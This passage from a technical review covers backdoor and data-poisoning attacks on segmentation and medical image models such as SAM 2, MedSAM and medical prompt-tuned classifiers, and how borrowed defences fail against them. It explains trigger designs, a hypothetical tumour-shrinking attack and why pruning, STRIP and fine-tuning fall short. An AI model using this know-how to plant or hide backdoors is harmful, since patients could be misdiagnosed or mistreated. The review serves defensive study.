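FIBA's lead over the blended image is also small. Both reduced the tumour's IoU to about 0.21, and their ASRs differ by less than the variation between repeated runs. FIBA's main advantage is that it is harder to see. Feng and colleagues argue that visible triggers do badly in segmentation because they corrupt the pixels they cover, but the blended image's result does not fit this explanation well.

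These networks have fixed classes, so the attacker could swap "tumour" for "kidney", which is impossible with SAM. In the BadVSFM study, a FIBA trigger was the weakest of the four tested on SAM 2, though that test used everyday videos, not CT scans.

### Medical models tested on everyday videos

Zhang, Sun and colleagues applied BadVSFM, their two-stage attack, to two medical versions of SAM 2. With a mask prompt, they report an ASR of 59.3% on MedSAM2 using the BadNets patch and 88.6% on BioSAM2 using the blended texture. ASR here is the share of video frames in which the model outputs no object pixels. Both figures come from DAVIS, which, like the second dataset, LVOS, consists of everyday videos. The experiments therefore show that an attacker can plant a backdoor in a medical model, but not how the backdoor behaves on a medical image.

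Mask prompts protected these models less than they protected SAM 2, where the same two triggers reached 48.3% and 66.1%. One possible reason is that retraining on medical data made the models worse at segmenting everyday objects. If so, the attack might be less successful on the medical scans they were made for. MedSAM2 also chooses which frames to keep in memory by confidence and dissimilarity rather than recency, which may affect how long a false mask persists. The study doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

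The attack could plausibly work on medical scans. A CT or MRI scan is a stack of slices, and a model like MedSAM2 can follow an organ through the stack much as SAM 2 follows an object through a video. A false mask on one slice could then affect the masks on neighbouring slices. But organs often have fainter edges than the objects in DAVIS, and scans are grey, so a backdoor trained on colour videos might not respond to its trigger in a CT slice. An attacker targeting hospitals would presumably train on medical images instead, which Zhang, Sun and colleagues did not try.

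### A backdoor that marks ownership

In *StealthMark*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put triggers into heart MRI, retinal photographs, heart ultrasound and colonoscopy images, and trained SAM and MedSAM on them. They wanted developers to be able to prove that someone had copied their model, so they designed the backdoor to leave the mask unchanged.

The method relies on how software turns a segmentation model's output into a mask, a step that users rarely see. The model gives each pixel a probability of belonging to the object, and the software marks the pixels above a threshold, such as 0.5. Yu and colleagues added a trigger to half of the images and trained the model to give background pixels in those images a probability of 0.05 instead of 0. The mask should stay the same because 0.05 is well below the threshold, but the background values in the probability map are slightly higher. A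 variant lowers the probability inside the object from 1 to about 0.85.

To check a suspected copy, the owner sends it a triggered image and gets back the probability map. A simple classifier decides whether the map shows the raised background. If it does, the owner's software displays a QR code identifying the owner. It does this using LIME, a tool that normally shows which parts of an image influenced a result. The check fails if the service returns only the finished mask.

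The attack success rate (ASR) in this study measures whether the watermark can be recognised. Yu and colleagues define it only as successful attempts divided by all attempts, but they later call it the "watermark detection rate". An ASR of 99% therefore doesn't mean that 99% of SAM's masks were wrong, and if the method works as intended, none were.

The right baseline for ASR is about 50%, not zero, because half of the test images contain the trigger and a classifier that guessed would be right about half the time. The results fit this reading. ASR was 50.7% when the team raised the background only to 0.001, and 54.0% when they shrank the trigger to a patch two pixels wide.

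The paper's summary gives an ASR above 95% and a Dice loss of less than 1% for SAM, but these figures don't hold for every trigger. SAM's ASR exceeded 95% in 14 of the 16 combinations of trigger and dataset. The two exceptions used a black edge as the trigger, with an ASR of 86.0% on retinal photographs and 76.7% on colonoscopy images. With noise as the trigger, Dice on the retinal photographs fell from 0.607 to 0.584, a loss of almost 4%.

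The black edge did badly on colonoscopy images because many of them already have black borders. Yu and colleagues found that the SAM version reported this trigger in 43% of images that did not contain it. False alarms were rare with a text trigger. (The stated rate of 0.0012% would be less than one image in the test set of 798, so it is probably a proportion, equal to 0.12%.)

Retraining also weakens the mark. After five epochs on a quarter of the clean training data, SAM's ASR on colonoscopy images fell from 98.2% to 72.1%, losing more than half of its margin over the 50% expected from guessing.

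StealthMark shows that SAM can learn to recognise a patch only four pixels wide in a 256-by-256-pixel medical image, without separate training stages for the encoder and decoder. This is somewhat relevant to whether ordinary poisoning can work on SAM 2. But half of the training images contained the trigger, and a faintly raised background doesn't conflict with what the user asked for. The model in the study's formulas also takes only an image as input, with no click or box.

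For comparison, Yu and colleagues also trained SAM and MedSAM with ordinary backdoors, and these models are more relevant to an actual attack. They tend to label object pixels as background and background pixels as object. The table shows Dice scores for the models with a patch trigger.

| Images | SAM, clean model | SAM, ordinary backdoor | SAM, StealthMark | MedSAM, clean model | MedSAM, ordinary backdoor |
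|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart MRI | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Retina | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Heart ultrasound | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Colonoscopy | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.59 |

Of the studies discussed here, this comes closest to a wrong-mask attack on SAM or MedSAM with medical images. But Yu and colleagues give no ASR for these models, and it is unclear whether the Dice scores cover only clean images or the half-triggered test set.

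The two readings lead to opposite conclusions. The paper attributes the losses to clean images, in which natural artefacts resemble the trigger. If so, the backdoors damaged normal performance so badly that anyone who tested the colonoscopy models would reject them. If the scores instead cover the mixed test set, SAM's 0.55 could mean the model scored 0.91 on clean images and about 0.2 on triggered ones, which would be a successful attack. The unchanged score on heart MRI would then mean the attack failed there. Separate Dice scores for clean and triggered images would show which reading is correct.

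### Cues that nobody planted

Yu and colleagues cite one earlier paper, *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (Lin, Weng and colleagues, 2024), as evidence that medical segmentation models are highly vulnerable to backdoor attacks. That paper studies shortcuts and involves no attacker or planted backdoor. Shortcuts are accidental cues that a model learns to rely on because they accompany the right answer in the training data.

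In pregnancy scans, sonographers freeze the ultrasound image and add text and calipers, the small markers they measure between. Lin and colleagues collected 3,775 such images, trained a segmentation network on 80% of them, and then digitally removed the markings from the test images. The Dice score fell from 0.77 to 0.71 for the head view and from 0.76 to 0.72 for the cervix view.

They also examined 110 screen recordings and compared the masks from before and after the sonographer marked a frozen image. The anatomy was identical, but the two masks for the cervix had an average Dice score of only 0.82. Training the network on images without markings raised the average to 0.97. In a second experiment, on photographs of skin lesions, a network learned that lesions are usually in the middle of the image and missed parts of those near the edge.

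A shortcut resembles a backdoor in reverse, because the model fails when the cue is missing. The losses on still images were much smaller than those in the FIBA experiment, but the study shows that a segmentation model can learn to depend on marks unrelated to an organ's shape without anyone intending it. An investigator therefore can't conclude that someone tampered with a model just because it reacts to calipers.

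### Learned prompts in models that classify

Some medical models can classify a tissue sample by comparing its image with text. The model turns the image and a phrase describing each possible class into vectors, then picks the class whose vector is most similar to the image's. Developers can adapt the model by replacing the fixed wording of the phrases with a learned prompt placed before the class name.

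An earlier attack, described in *Backdoor Attack on Unpaired Medical Image-Text Foundation Models* (2024), assumed that the attacker could tamper with MedCLIP, a chest X-ray model of this kind, before its release. In *BAPLe*, Hanif, Shamshad and colleagues (2024) showed that tampering with the learned prompt is enough. In their scenario, a hospital sends a few labelled images to a service provider and receives a prompt for its task. The provider plants the backdoor in the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

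The attacker trains the prompt, φ, together with a faint noise pattern, δ. The noise may change each pixel by at most 8/255 of the brightness range. The trigger also includes a patch of 24 by 24 pixels in the bottom left corner. If L measures classification error, y is the correct class and t is the attacker's class, training minimises

Σ L(f(x; φ), y) + Σ L(f(T(x); φ), t),

where the first sum covers the clean images and the second the poisoned ones. Because the prompt and the noise adapt to each other, the attack needs very little data. In one experiment with nine types of tissue, 8 of the 288 training images were poisoned. (Hanif and colleagues call this a poisoning rate of 5%, but 8 out of 288 is 2.8%.)

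The success rate here is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the attacker's class. Hanif and colleagues report more than 90% in the nine-class experiment. In *BAPLe++*, Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on four models, testing each on three datasets, and measured success rates between 82% and 100%. Accuracy on images without the trigger usually stayed within a few percentage points of a clean prompt's, but for MedCLIP on one X-ray dataset it fell from 0.585 to 0.472.

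The trained noise helps the attack much more on some models than on others. On BioMedCLIP, a model for many types of medical image, an ordinary patch trigger already succeeded in 94% to 100% of cases when the attacker trained only a prompt. On MedCLIP, it succeeded in 28% to 51% of cases, and BAPLe raised this to more than 99%.

Khan and colleagues then tested whether the attack transfers. They took a prompt and noise trained on one model, applied them unchanged to another, and calculated

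loss in transfer = success of an attack trained on the second model − success of the transferred attack.

The attack transferred from MedCLIP to BioMedCLIP with a loss of less than 0.1, but became much weaker in the other direction. BioMedCLIP's susceptibility to even a plain patch may explain part of this difference. Between PLIP and QuiltNet, two models for tissue samples, transfer depended much more on the dataset than on the direction. The attack transferred worst on Kather, a set of bowel cancer images, and almost without loss on DigestPath, which contains other images of the digestive system.

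On DigestPath, however, the transferred prompts also lost substantial clean accuracy. A hospital that tested such a prompt would probably discard it. A badly fitting prompt might also lead the model to choose the attacker's class even without a trigger, and those errors would inflate the measured success rate. Counting how often the transferred prompts chose the attacker's class on clean images would show whether this happened.

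These experiments are strong evidence that a small file can carry a backdoor into a medical model, and sometimes from one model to another. They tell us little about masks, because a classifier has only one label to change and no click or box to pull its answer back towards the correct object. The learned vectors that Haralovic and colleagues inserted into MedSAM's image encoder could in principle carry a backdoor in a similar way, but BAPLe places its prompt in a text encoder, which MedSAM doesn't have.

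### How a trigger could reach a clinical image

An attacker doesn't always need access to the image file. Doctors often draw on the skin near a suspicious mole, and Nikulins, Poļaka and Sudars (2026), in *Evaluating Binary, Perlin Noise, and Physical Mark Backdoor Attacks*, used these pen marks as a trigger. They found 335 marked photographs in a public collection, of which 294 showed benign lesions, and labelled all of them malignant. A classifier trained on these and several thousand other photographs then classified 96% of the marked test images as malignant. Only a tenth of the data was used for testing, so this figure is probably based on about 34 marked photographs.

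The same team also made a trigger from the black background of brain MRI scans by changing the brightness of every background pixel from 0 to 1, a difference that no one could see. The trigger worked every time on three classifiers. But it is fragile, because much medical software rescales the brightness of each image, which can turn the 1s back into 0s. An attacker would need to know how the hospital prepares its images.

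An attacker can also add a trigger before the image is reconstructed. A CT scanner records raw measurements from many angles, and a computer reconstructs the image from them. A simple square added to the raw data spreads through the reconstructed image as visible damage. In *Inject Backdoor in Measured Data to Jeopardize Full-Stack Medical Image Analysis System*, Yang, Chen and colleagues therefore calculated which measurements matter for the image and which for the diagnosis, and used this to design a pattern that survives reconstruction.

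Their pattern made a COVID-19 classifier give the attacker's answer for 98.4% of triggered images. The images remained almost identical to the originals, with a structural similarity of 0.98 out of 1. A version made without regard for image quality succeeded every time but reduced the similarity to 0.05, which anyone would notice. The team split the data by image rather than by patient, so images of the same person may have appeared in both the training and test sets and made the classifier look more reliable than it is.

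Yang and colleagues write that a hacker needs access only to the scanner or to the data on its way to the computer. That is true when the attacker uses the trigger, but someone must already have trained the classifier on poisoned data. The attack therefore requires both the poisoning and this later access. Yang and colleagues leave segmentation to future work, as do Nikulins and colleagues.

The attacker also has to choose between a trigger that is easy to place and one that is rare. Pen marks, calipers and black borders don't look suspicious, but they also occur in ordinary patients' images and would cause wrong results there too. The false alarms on colonoscopy images show how often this can happen. A rare pattern in the raw scanner data avoids this problem but requires much more access.

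Doctors are unlikely to catch a well-chosen trigger by looking at the image. Yu and colleagues asked five senior clinicians to assess a mix of original and triggered images without knowing which were which. The clinicians could not tell images with noise or a black edge from the originals. They noticed the text and patch triggers but judged that neither affected the diagnosis. They saw only the input images, so the test doesn't show whether they would have noticed a wrong mask.

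### Which wrong masks a clinician would notice

An empty mask is hard to miss when a radiologist has just drawn a box around a visible tumour. The radiologist would probably redraw the box and then outline the tumour by hand, which takes time but may not harm the patient. An empty mask is more dangerous when software processes a whole scan automatically and reports only a total volume. It is also more dangerous with SAM 3, where an empty result for the phrase "tumour" can simply mean that there is no tumour.

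FIBA's result is harder to notice because the kidney still has a clean outline. A radiologist studying the scan would see the unlabelled tumour, but someone reading only a table of measurements would not.

A mask that is slightly too small may be harder to notice than either. The following example is an illustration and doesn't come from any experiment. Suppose a tumour is a perfect sphere 20 mm across, and a backdoored model outlines it as a sphere 16 mm across with the same centre. The outline is only 2 mm too far in on each side. Volume depends on the cube of the diameter, so the model measures

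(16/20)³ = 0.512

of the true volume. The other 49% is missing.

On the slice through the centre, area depends on the square of the diameter. The false outline has 64% of the correct area and lies entirely inside it, which gives

Dice = 2 × 0.64 / (0.64 + 1) = 0.78.

A Dice of 0.78 on the central slice would not stand out, since MedSAM and MedSAM-3 scored about the same on tumours when given a box prompt. The false mask's Dice is highest on that slice. It falls to 0.61 on a slice 6 mm above the centre, and the top and bottom 2 mm of the tumour have no mask. Dice for the whole sphere is 0.68.

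The radiologist has no correct mask to compare with and sees only a smooth outline slightly inside the tumour's edge, where the true boundary may be blurred anyway. If the trigger were present only in a follow-up scan, an unchanged tumour would seem to have lost half its volume, and a doctor might conclude that a failing treatment was working. In radiotherapy, a planner who relied on the mask might underdose the outer 2 mm of the tumour.

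The usual success rates would describe this attack poorly. The next table uses them to compare the backdoored model in the illustration with a clean model that outlines the tumour perfectly. All rows except the last refer to the central slice.

| Measure | Clean model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| ASR: mask entirely empty | 0% | 0% |
| ASR: share of tumour pixels labelled as background | 0% | 36% |
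| ASR: IoU with the attacker's 16 mm mask | 64% | 100% |
| Dice with the correct mask | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Change in measured volume | 0% | −49% |

The first rule misses the attack completely. The third gives a perfect clean model an ASR of 64%, because the attacker's mask is so close to the correct one. Only the change in volume directly shows the error that would affect treatment. Yu and colleagues report a score that compares the sizes of the predicted and correct masks, but it uses the absolute difference, so it doesn't show whether a model makes tumours too small or too large.

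For a medical attack of this kind, researchers would need to report how much the segmented volume grows or shrinks when the trigger is added to the same scans. Existing experiments with altered shapes are only a rough guide. BadVSFM was only partly successful at imposing a circle. Zhang, Tian and colleagues report an ASR above 0.90 for all three of their attacks on SAM 2, including mask distortion, but don't define the score. Shrinking a mask may be easier than imposing a circle, because the false outline agrees with the user's click or box and the model has to move the edge by only a few pixels.

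## Testing defences borrowed from image classification

Researchers designed most published backdoor defences for image classifiers, but several teams have tried some of them on segmentation models they had backdoored. Zhang, Sun and colleagues tested five against BadVSFM on SAM 2. Zhang, Tian and colleagues tested six on fixed-class models, against BadSeg and three older attacks. The two studies cover eight methods between them. Their results differ on the simplest method, further training on clean images, which roughly halved the success of BadSeg but did nothing useful against BadVSFM.

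| Defence | Underlying assumption | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Further training on clean images overwrites the backdoor | Clean images with correct masks |
| Pruning | Channels that are quiet on clean images serve the trigger | Clean images |
| PGBD | The trigger pushes the model's activations towards the attacker's class | Clean images with labels |
| Spectral Signatures | Poisoned samples stand apart in the model's features | The original training data |
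| Anti-backdoor learning (ABL) | Models learn poisoned samples faster than clean ones | The original training data |
| STRIP | The trigger fixes the output, whatever else is in the image | Some clean images |
| TeCo | Triggered images react unevenly to different kinds of damage | The image to be checked |
| Beatrix | The trigger causes unusual combinations of internal activity | Clean images |

Spectral Signatures and ABL look for poisoned samples in the training set, so someone who has only downloaded a model's weights, like the victim in the BadVSFM scenario, cannot use them. Zhang, Sun and colleagues included Spectral Signatures anyway, which gave the defender access to a training set that the victim would not have. Fine-tuning, pruning, PGBD and Beatrix need access to the model's internals, so a hospital that sends its scans to an online service cannot use them. STRIP and TeCo need only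 the model's outputs.

### Repairing the model

In fine-tuning, the defender continues training the model on images without triggers, hoping that the link between the trigger and the false mask fades. This relies on the fact that neural networks tend to forget what they are no longer trained on. That tendency is not specific to classifiers, so there is no obvious reason why the defence should fail for segmentation models.

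The studies all used ten epochs on 1%, 5% or 10% of the clean training data. The next table also includes an earlier test by Lan and colleagues on their own Influencer attack. For SAM 2, the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of video frames with an entirely empty mask. For the fixed-class models, it is the share of the victim's pixels that receive the attacker's label.

| Model and attack | No defence | 1% clean data | 5% | 10% |
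|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 2, BadVSFM, click | 93.0% | 97.4% | 97.9% | 97.8% |
| SAM 2, BadVSFM, box | 92.2% | 90.8% | 98.3% | 98.4% |
| SAM 2, BadVSFM, mask | 48.3% | 49.3% | 44.4% | 44.1% |
| BadSeg study: car to person | 93.5% | 92.9% | 60.7% | 49.0% |
| BadSeg study: road to car | 98.4% | 97.6% | 72.3% | 58.1% |
| BadSeg study: object-free attack | 78.6% | 75.9% | 48.9% | 31.2% |
| BadSeg study: Influencer attack | 83.1% | 80.2% | 52.6% | 38.7% |
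| Influencer study: basic version | 93.0% | 91.1% | 41.7% | 7.7% |
| Influencer study: nearest-neighbour injection | 95.5% | 95.2% | 59.1% | 55.1% |
| Influencer study: pixel random labelling | 96.8% | 95.5% | 47.1% | 29.5% |

On the fixed-class models, 1% of the clean data was too little and 5% made a large difference. For Cityscapes, those shares are about 30 and 150 images. (The last column of the Influencer rows is less certain, since an appendix figure gives 15% instead of 10%.)

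Zhang, Tian and colleagues conclude that their attacks resist fine-tuning better than older ones, because their ASRs remain 10 to 20 points above the Influencer attack's. Much of that gap existed before fine-tuning. The car-to-person attack started 10.4 points ahead of the Influencer attack and finished 10.3 points ahead. They do not report the fine-tuned models' clean performance, so any loss caused by fine-tuning is unknown.

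Fine-tuning SAM 2 with 10% clean data left the backdoor in place but removed the symptom most likely to make a careful user suspicious of a BadVSFM model, its weak performance with a click. Mean IoU on ordinary frames rose from 0.556 to 0.784 with a click, while ASR rose too. With a box, mean IoU fell from 0.852 to 0.804.

Most layers of an image model produce a stack of channels, each of which responds to some feature of the image. To prune a model, the defender runs clean images through it and measures each channel's average activity. A channel that is almost inactive on clean images may exist only to detect the trigger, so the defender sets the least active channels to zero.

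This assumption held up poorly on segmentation models. When Lan and colleagues removed up to 30 of the 256 channels in DeepLabV3's last convolutional layer, the basic Influencer attack's ASR fell only from 93.0% to 84.3%, while mean IoU on clean images fell from 73.2% to 57.8%. The quiet channels were therefore helping to segment clean images, perhaps by outlining classes that appear in few of them. Zhang, Tian and colleagues removed up to 10% of the channels, which lowered no attack's ASR by more than 1.5 points. They suggest that a segmentation model spreads information about the trigger over many positions and channels, but they didn't test this.

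Pruning has a further problem on SAM 2. BadVSFM changes the image encoder so that its embeddings of triggered frames contain little information about the object. If the pruned layer comes after the point where this information is lost, silencing the layer's channels can't restore it. Zhang, Sun and colleagues pruned "the last convolutional layer" but don't specify where in SAM 2 it is.

PGBD (prototype-guided backdoor defence) calculates a typical internal activation, or prototype, for each class, then fine-tunes the model with a penalty on activations that move towards the attacker's target class. Unlike a fixed-class segmentation model, SAM 2 has no classes from which to build prototypes. The defender could use "object" and "background" instead, but the background is everything the user doesn't point at, so its prototype would average over very different things. Zhang, Sun and colleagues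 report adapting PGBD to video segmentation but don't describe how.

The next table shows how the defences performed on SAM 2, with mean IoU on clean frames in the last column.

| Defence | ASR, click | ASR, box | ASR, mask | Clean mean IoU, click |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | 92.2% | 48.3% | 0.556 |
| Pruning, 5 channels | 91.5% | 92.3% | 46.7% | 0.544 |
| Pruning, 30 channels | 98.2% | 96.6% | 42.4% | 0.538 |
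| PGBD | 91.5% | 91.9% | 45.3% | 0.544 |
| Spectral Signatures | 97.9% | 88.8% | 53.2% | 0.820 |
| STRIP | 97.9% | 92.2% | 53.0% | 0.834 |
| Fine-tuning, 10% clean data | 97.8% | 98.4% | 44.1% | 0.784 |

The largest reduction in ASR is 5.9 points, from pruning 30 channels with a mask prompt. Even that may be noise, because in another experiment the same team measured an ASR of 42.7% with a mask prompt and no defence, almost the same as the 42.4% after pruning. With click prompts, every reported score for PGBD matches the score for pruning five channels, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

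Pruning 30 channels also raised ASR with a click and a box. This may be because a damaged model tends to produce empty masks anyway. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in object detectors, which draw boxes around objects, in tests that pruned up to 90% of the channels. ASR rose steadily with more pruning for attacks that make objects disappear. For other attacks, it fell below 50% on three detectors, but only once the detectors had largely stopped working. A defence that weakens the model can therefore appear to strengthen an attack meant to make an object vanish. Damage to the model can't explain the fine-tuning result, because the fine-tuned SAM 2 segmented clean frames well.

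### Cleaning the training data

Spectral Signatures is a method for finding poisoned samples in a training set. The defender records the feature vector hᵢ that the trained model computes for each sample i, subtracts the average vector h̄, and finds the direction v in which the vectors vary most. Each sample then gets the score

sᵢ = ((hᵢ − h̄) · v)².

If the poisoned samples form a separate group, they lie far out along v and have the highest scores. The defender deletes those samples and retrains the model.

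For a classifier, the defender does this separately for each label. Among images labelled "cat", the trigger may be the largest source of variation. A segmentation sample has no single label, so the defender has to compare whole scenes, and the difference between a beach and a motorway may be larger than the difference made by a small trigger patch.

However, the method should have a good chance against BadVSFM, because Stage 1 of the attack pushes all triggered frames towards the same embedding, so they should form an unusually tight group. Surprisingly, ASR hardly fell. Zhang, Sun and colleagues don't report which features they used or how many poisoned samples the method found, so it's unclear whether detection failed or something went wrong afterwards.

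With a click as the prompt, mean IoU on clean images rose from 0.556 in the backdoored model to 0.820, and ASR rose to 97.9%. Fine-tuning had much the same effect, which suggests that the team may have deleted the suspicious samples and then continued training from the backdoored weights. That would amount to fine-tuning, and the backdoor could survive even if they had deleted every poisoned sample. Training again from an unmodified copy of SAM 2 would be a fairer test.

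ABL works during training. A classifier usually learns a trigger quickly, because a fixed patch is easier to recognise than a cat, so poisoned samples tend to have an unusually low error in the first epochs. The defender sets the samples with the lowest error aside as suspects and later trains the model to do worse on them. With S for the suspects, C for the remaining samples and ℓ for the error on one sample, the second phase minimises

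average of ℓ over C − average of ℓ over S.

The minus sign makes the model unlearn whatever the suspects have in common.

A segmentation sample's error is an average over all its pixels. If a car covers 5% of a street scene, the other 95% of the pixels still have correct labels and mostly determine how quickly the model learns the image. An empty road is easier to learn than a crowded crossing, with or without a trigger. Zhang, Tian and colleagues plotted the errors of clean and poisoned samples and found that the two sets of errors largely overlapped.

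ABL therefore had a small effect. It reduced ASR from 94% to 78% for both car to person and car to road, and from 83% to 72% for the Influencer attack. Clean mean IoU for the car-to-person model fell from 0.63 to 0.55. The team credits ABL with stopping the Hidden Backdoor Attack, but that attack's ASR was only 18.2% before ABL and 15.9% after.

Brosch and Maag also ran ABL on two fixed-class networks, as a baseline for their own defence, and their results were more extreme. On DeepLabV3+, ASR fell from 86% to 1% for *ConSeg*, but only from 97% to 90% for car to person. Mean IoU on benign images, averaged over eight attacks, dropped from 73% to 41%. On SegFormer it dropped from 76% to 23%, which makes the model useless for driving. Unlearning does this kind of damage when clean images are wrongly flagged as suspect, although the published figures don't show how many were.

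ABL could not have helped against BadVSFM because the attacker runs the training and has no reason to apply it. It would be more relevant to a hospital that trains a model on data from several sources.

### Spotting triggered images

The remaining methods leave the model as it is and try to recognise triggered images when they arrive.

STRIP blends the incoming image with several others and watches the output. A clean picture of a cat blended with a picture of a lorry confuses a classifier, so its answers vary. A triggered image keeps producing the attacker's label as long as the trigger remains visible. STRIP measures the uncertainty of the answers as entropy,

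H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ,

where pₖ is the probability of class k, and flags images whose entropy is suspiciously low.

A segmentation model produces an entropy value for every pixel. Zhang, Tian and colleagues averaged these values over the image, which dilutes the signal. If the trigger lowers entropy by 0.4 on a car that covers 5% of the image, the average falls by 0.02, less than the ordinary difference between a simple scene and a busy one.

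The assumption fits an empty target mask in SAM 2 better, since the backdoored model should keep returning an empty mask whatever the defender blends in. Average entropy is still a poor way to detect this, because most of the frame is confidently labelled as background even in a normal mask. Comparing the masks with one another would be more informative. Zhang, Sun and colleagues looked for outputs that stayed the same when the input changed, which sounds closer to this idea, but they report only a new ASR and a clean mean IoU of 0.834 with a click prompt, not how many triggered frames STRIP caught. A detector doesn't change the model, so a score that high means they either retrained the model or left some frames out of the test.

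TeCo damages the image in 15 ways, such as blur, noise, fog and compression, and increases the severity of each until the prediction breaks. For a clean image, the prediction should break at a similar severity for each type of damage. For a triggered image, the prediction may withstand heavy fog but break under slight blur, because the blur destroys the trigger. TeCo flags images for which these severities vary widely.

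For masks, the test needs a rule for when a prediction counts as broken. Zhang, Tian and colleagues counted it as broken when its overlap with the prediction for the undamaged image fell below a threshold. If the trigger controls only one car, losing the trigger changes only the prediction for that car's pixels, and the overlap for the whole street scene may hardly change. It is also unclear which version of the test they ran. Their appendix describes the comparison of breaking points, while the main text describes flagging any image whose overlap drops too far, which would measure general fragility.

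Beatrix examines which channels are active together. If Fᵢ(u) is the activity of channel i at position u, it calculates

Gᵢⱼ = Σᵤ Fᵢ(u) Fⱼ(u)

for each pair of channels, along with similar sums over powers of the activities. These numbers are large when two channels respond in the same places. Beatrix learns the normal range for each class from clean images and flags an image that falls outside it.

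Since a street scene has no single class, Zhang, Tian and colleagues assigned each image to the class that covers the most pixels, often road. This groups very different scenes together, which widens the normal range. They also took the class from the correct label map, which a defender wouldn't have for a new image. In a second version, they used only the features of cars.

The table shows the share of triggered images that each detector flagged, with the share of clean images it wrongly flagged in brackets. TeCo's figures are for its most sensitive setting and Beatrix's are for the version based on cars. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the published scores.

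| Attack | STRIP | TeCo | Beatrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influencer | 4% (12%) | 31% (16%) | 20% (14%) |
| Car to person | 11% (25%) | 17% (17%) | 0% (0%) |
| Car to road | 9% (8%) | 38% (16%) | 0% (0%) |
| Road to car | 10% (6%) | 12% (15%) | 11% (8%) |
| Pavement to road | 4% (6%) | 14% (17%) | 55% (24%) |

STRIP did no better than chance, and against the car-to-person attack it flagged clean images more than twice as often as triggered ones. TeCo had some success against the two attacks that turn cars into road and might be worth improving for that purpose, but it raised false alarms on one in six images, which is too many for a driver-assistance system.

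Beatrix's best result was 55%, on the pavement-to-road attack. Zhang, Tian and colleagues attribute it to the large area that this attack affects, which would shift the model's internal statistics more. But the attack also puts several triggers into the image instead of one, which might be enough to explain the result. Running the attack with a single trigger would help separate the two explanations, though a single trigger also makes the attack much weaker.

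STRIP's published accuracy of 64% for pavement to road is no better than chance. The team describes a test set of 250 clean and 250 poisoned images, but the published scores are possible only if about a third of the images counted as poisoned. A detector that never flagged anything would then have been right 66% of the time.

### Why fine-tuning helped in one study and not the other

The difference in scoring rules can't explain the conflict. The SAM 2 rule is stricter for the attacker, because a frame with even a few object pixels counts as a failed attack. If fine-tuning had partly restored the objects, ASR should have dropped sharply, but almost 98% of frames were still completely empty with a click prompt.

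Fine-tuning also clearly changed SAM 2, since its clean performance with a click improved so much, but the training could still have been too weak to affect the backdoor. DAVIS contains only 150 videos, so 10% is at most 15. Zhang, Sun and colleagues don't give the learning rate or state whether they fine-tuned the whole model. If they trained only the decoder, the backdoored encoder would not have changed.

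A more general explanation is that clean images never activate the trigger. Suppose part of the network has an activity h(x) that is zero unless the trigger is present, and that it influences the output z through a weight w. During fine-tuning, the gradient for that weight is

∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂z) · h(x),

where L is the error. On clean images h(x) is zero, so the gradient is zero and the weight stays where it is. Clean training can then damage the backdoor only indirectly, by changing other weights that the backdoor also uses.

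This applies to every backdoor, including those that fine-tuning weakened, so the different results would have to come from how much each backdoor shares with normal segmentation. BadVSFM explicitly trains the encoder to separate triggered frames from clean ones. Ordinary poisoning does not, and the model may use many of the same features to recognise cars and to relabel them. Clean training would then disturb both. BadVSFM's encoder would need little change during clean training because it already handles clean frames well, and clean performance could improve mainly through the decoder.

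That account is plausible but untested. Zhang, Tian and colleagues suggest that the backdoors in their own attacks survive fine-tuning because segmentation models mix the trigger's features with ordinary ones, which is nearly the opposite explanation. They have no experiment to support this either.

The gradient measurements on BadVSFM don't settle the question. After the attack, clean and triggered frames had opposing gradients, with a mean cosine of −0.214. If g₁ is the clean gradient, g₂ the triggered one and η the size of a training step, a step on clean data changes the error on the triggered frame by about

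−η g₁ · g₂.

When the gradients oppose each other, this is positive, so clean training should push the model away from the attacker's mask, the opposite of what happened. But the cosine doesn't measure the gradients' lengths, and once a model has learned the backdoor thoroughly, g₂ may be so short that the effect is negligible. The prediction also holds only if the team calculated g₂ with the attacker's mask as the correct answer, which they don't state.

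How well fine-tuning works may also depend on the type of model. In the closest thing to a controlled comparison, Brosch and Maag tested it against the same eight attacks on two fixed-class networks. On DeepLabV3+, a convolutional network, it cut the attack success rate from 97% to 12% for pixel random labelling and from 95% to 13% for car to road. On SegFormer, a transformer like SAM 2's encoder, it cut no attack's success rate by more than 4.4 points.

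But fine-tuning also cut DeepLabV3+'s mean IoU on benign images from 73% to 38%, while SegFormer's fell only from 76% to 73%. Fine-tuning may have worked on DeepLabV3+ largely because it damaged the network, and a harsher setting might have weakened the backdoors in SegFormer too. Even on DeepLabV3+, some attacks survived. The car-to-person attack kept an ASR of 82%, and the pavement-to-road attack's ASR rose slightly to 98%. Results on fine-tuning therefore conflict among fixed-class models too, not just among promptable or video models.

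There is also some evidence that SAM's design doesn't protect a backdoor by itself. Yu and colleagues planted their StealthMark ownership mark in SAM without separate training stages, and brief fine-tuning weakened it considerably. This suggests that two-stage training is at least part of why BadVSFM survives. The comparison is loose, because an ownership mark that leaves the segmentation mask unchanged is a much subtler behaviour than producing an empty mask.

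To test the explanation, researchers could fine-tune the encoder and decoder of a BadVSFM model separately and measure how close triggered frames remain to the attacker's target embedding after each epoch. If the frames stayed close while clean performance improved, the separation would be the likely cause. If they moved away but the masks stayed empty, the decoder would be maintaining the backdoor.

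### How far the tests can be trusted

In nearly all of these experiments, the people who adapted the defence had also designed the attack, so they had little incentive to spend weeks making the defence work. *ConSeg* likewise reports that its own attack evades fine-tuning, STRIP, TeCo and a detector based on image frequencies. Brosch and Maag didn't invent the attacks they tested, but they were promoting a competing defence, which looks better when other defences perform badly. Fine-tuning that halves a model's clean performance suggests poorly chosen settings more than a limit of the method.

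Some of the adaptations also left out parts of the original methods. Brosch and Maag describe pruning as removing channels with low activation and then fine-tuning on clean data, but the three attack studies describe only the removal. Since fine-tuning weakened many of the attacks on fixed-class models, the combination might have worked better there than pruning alone.

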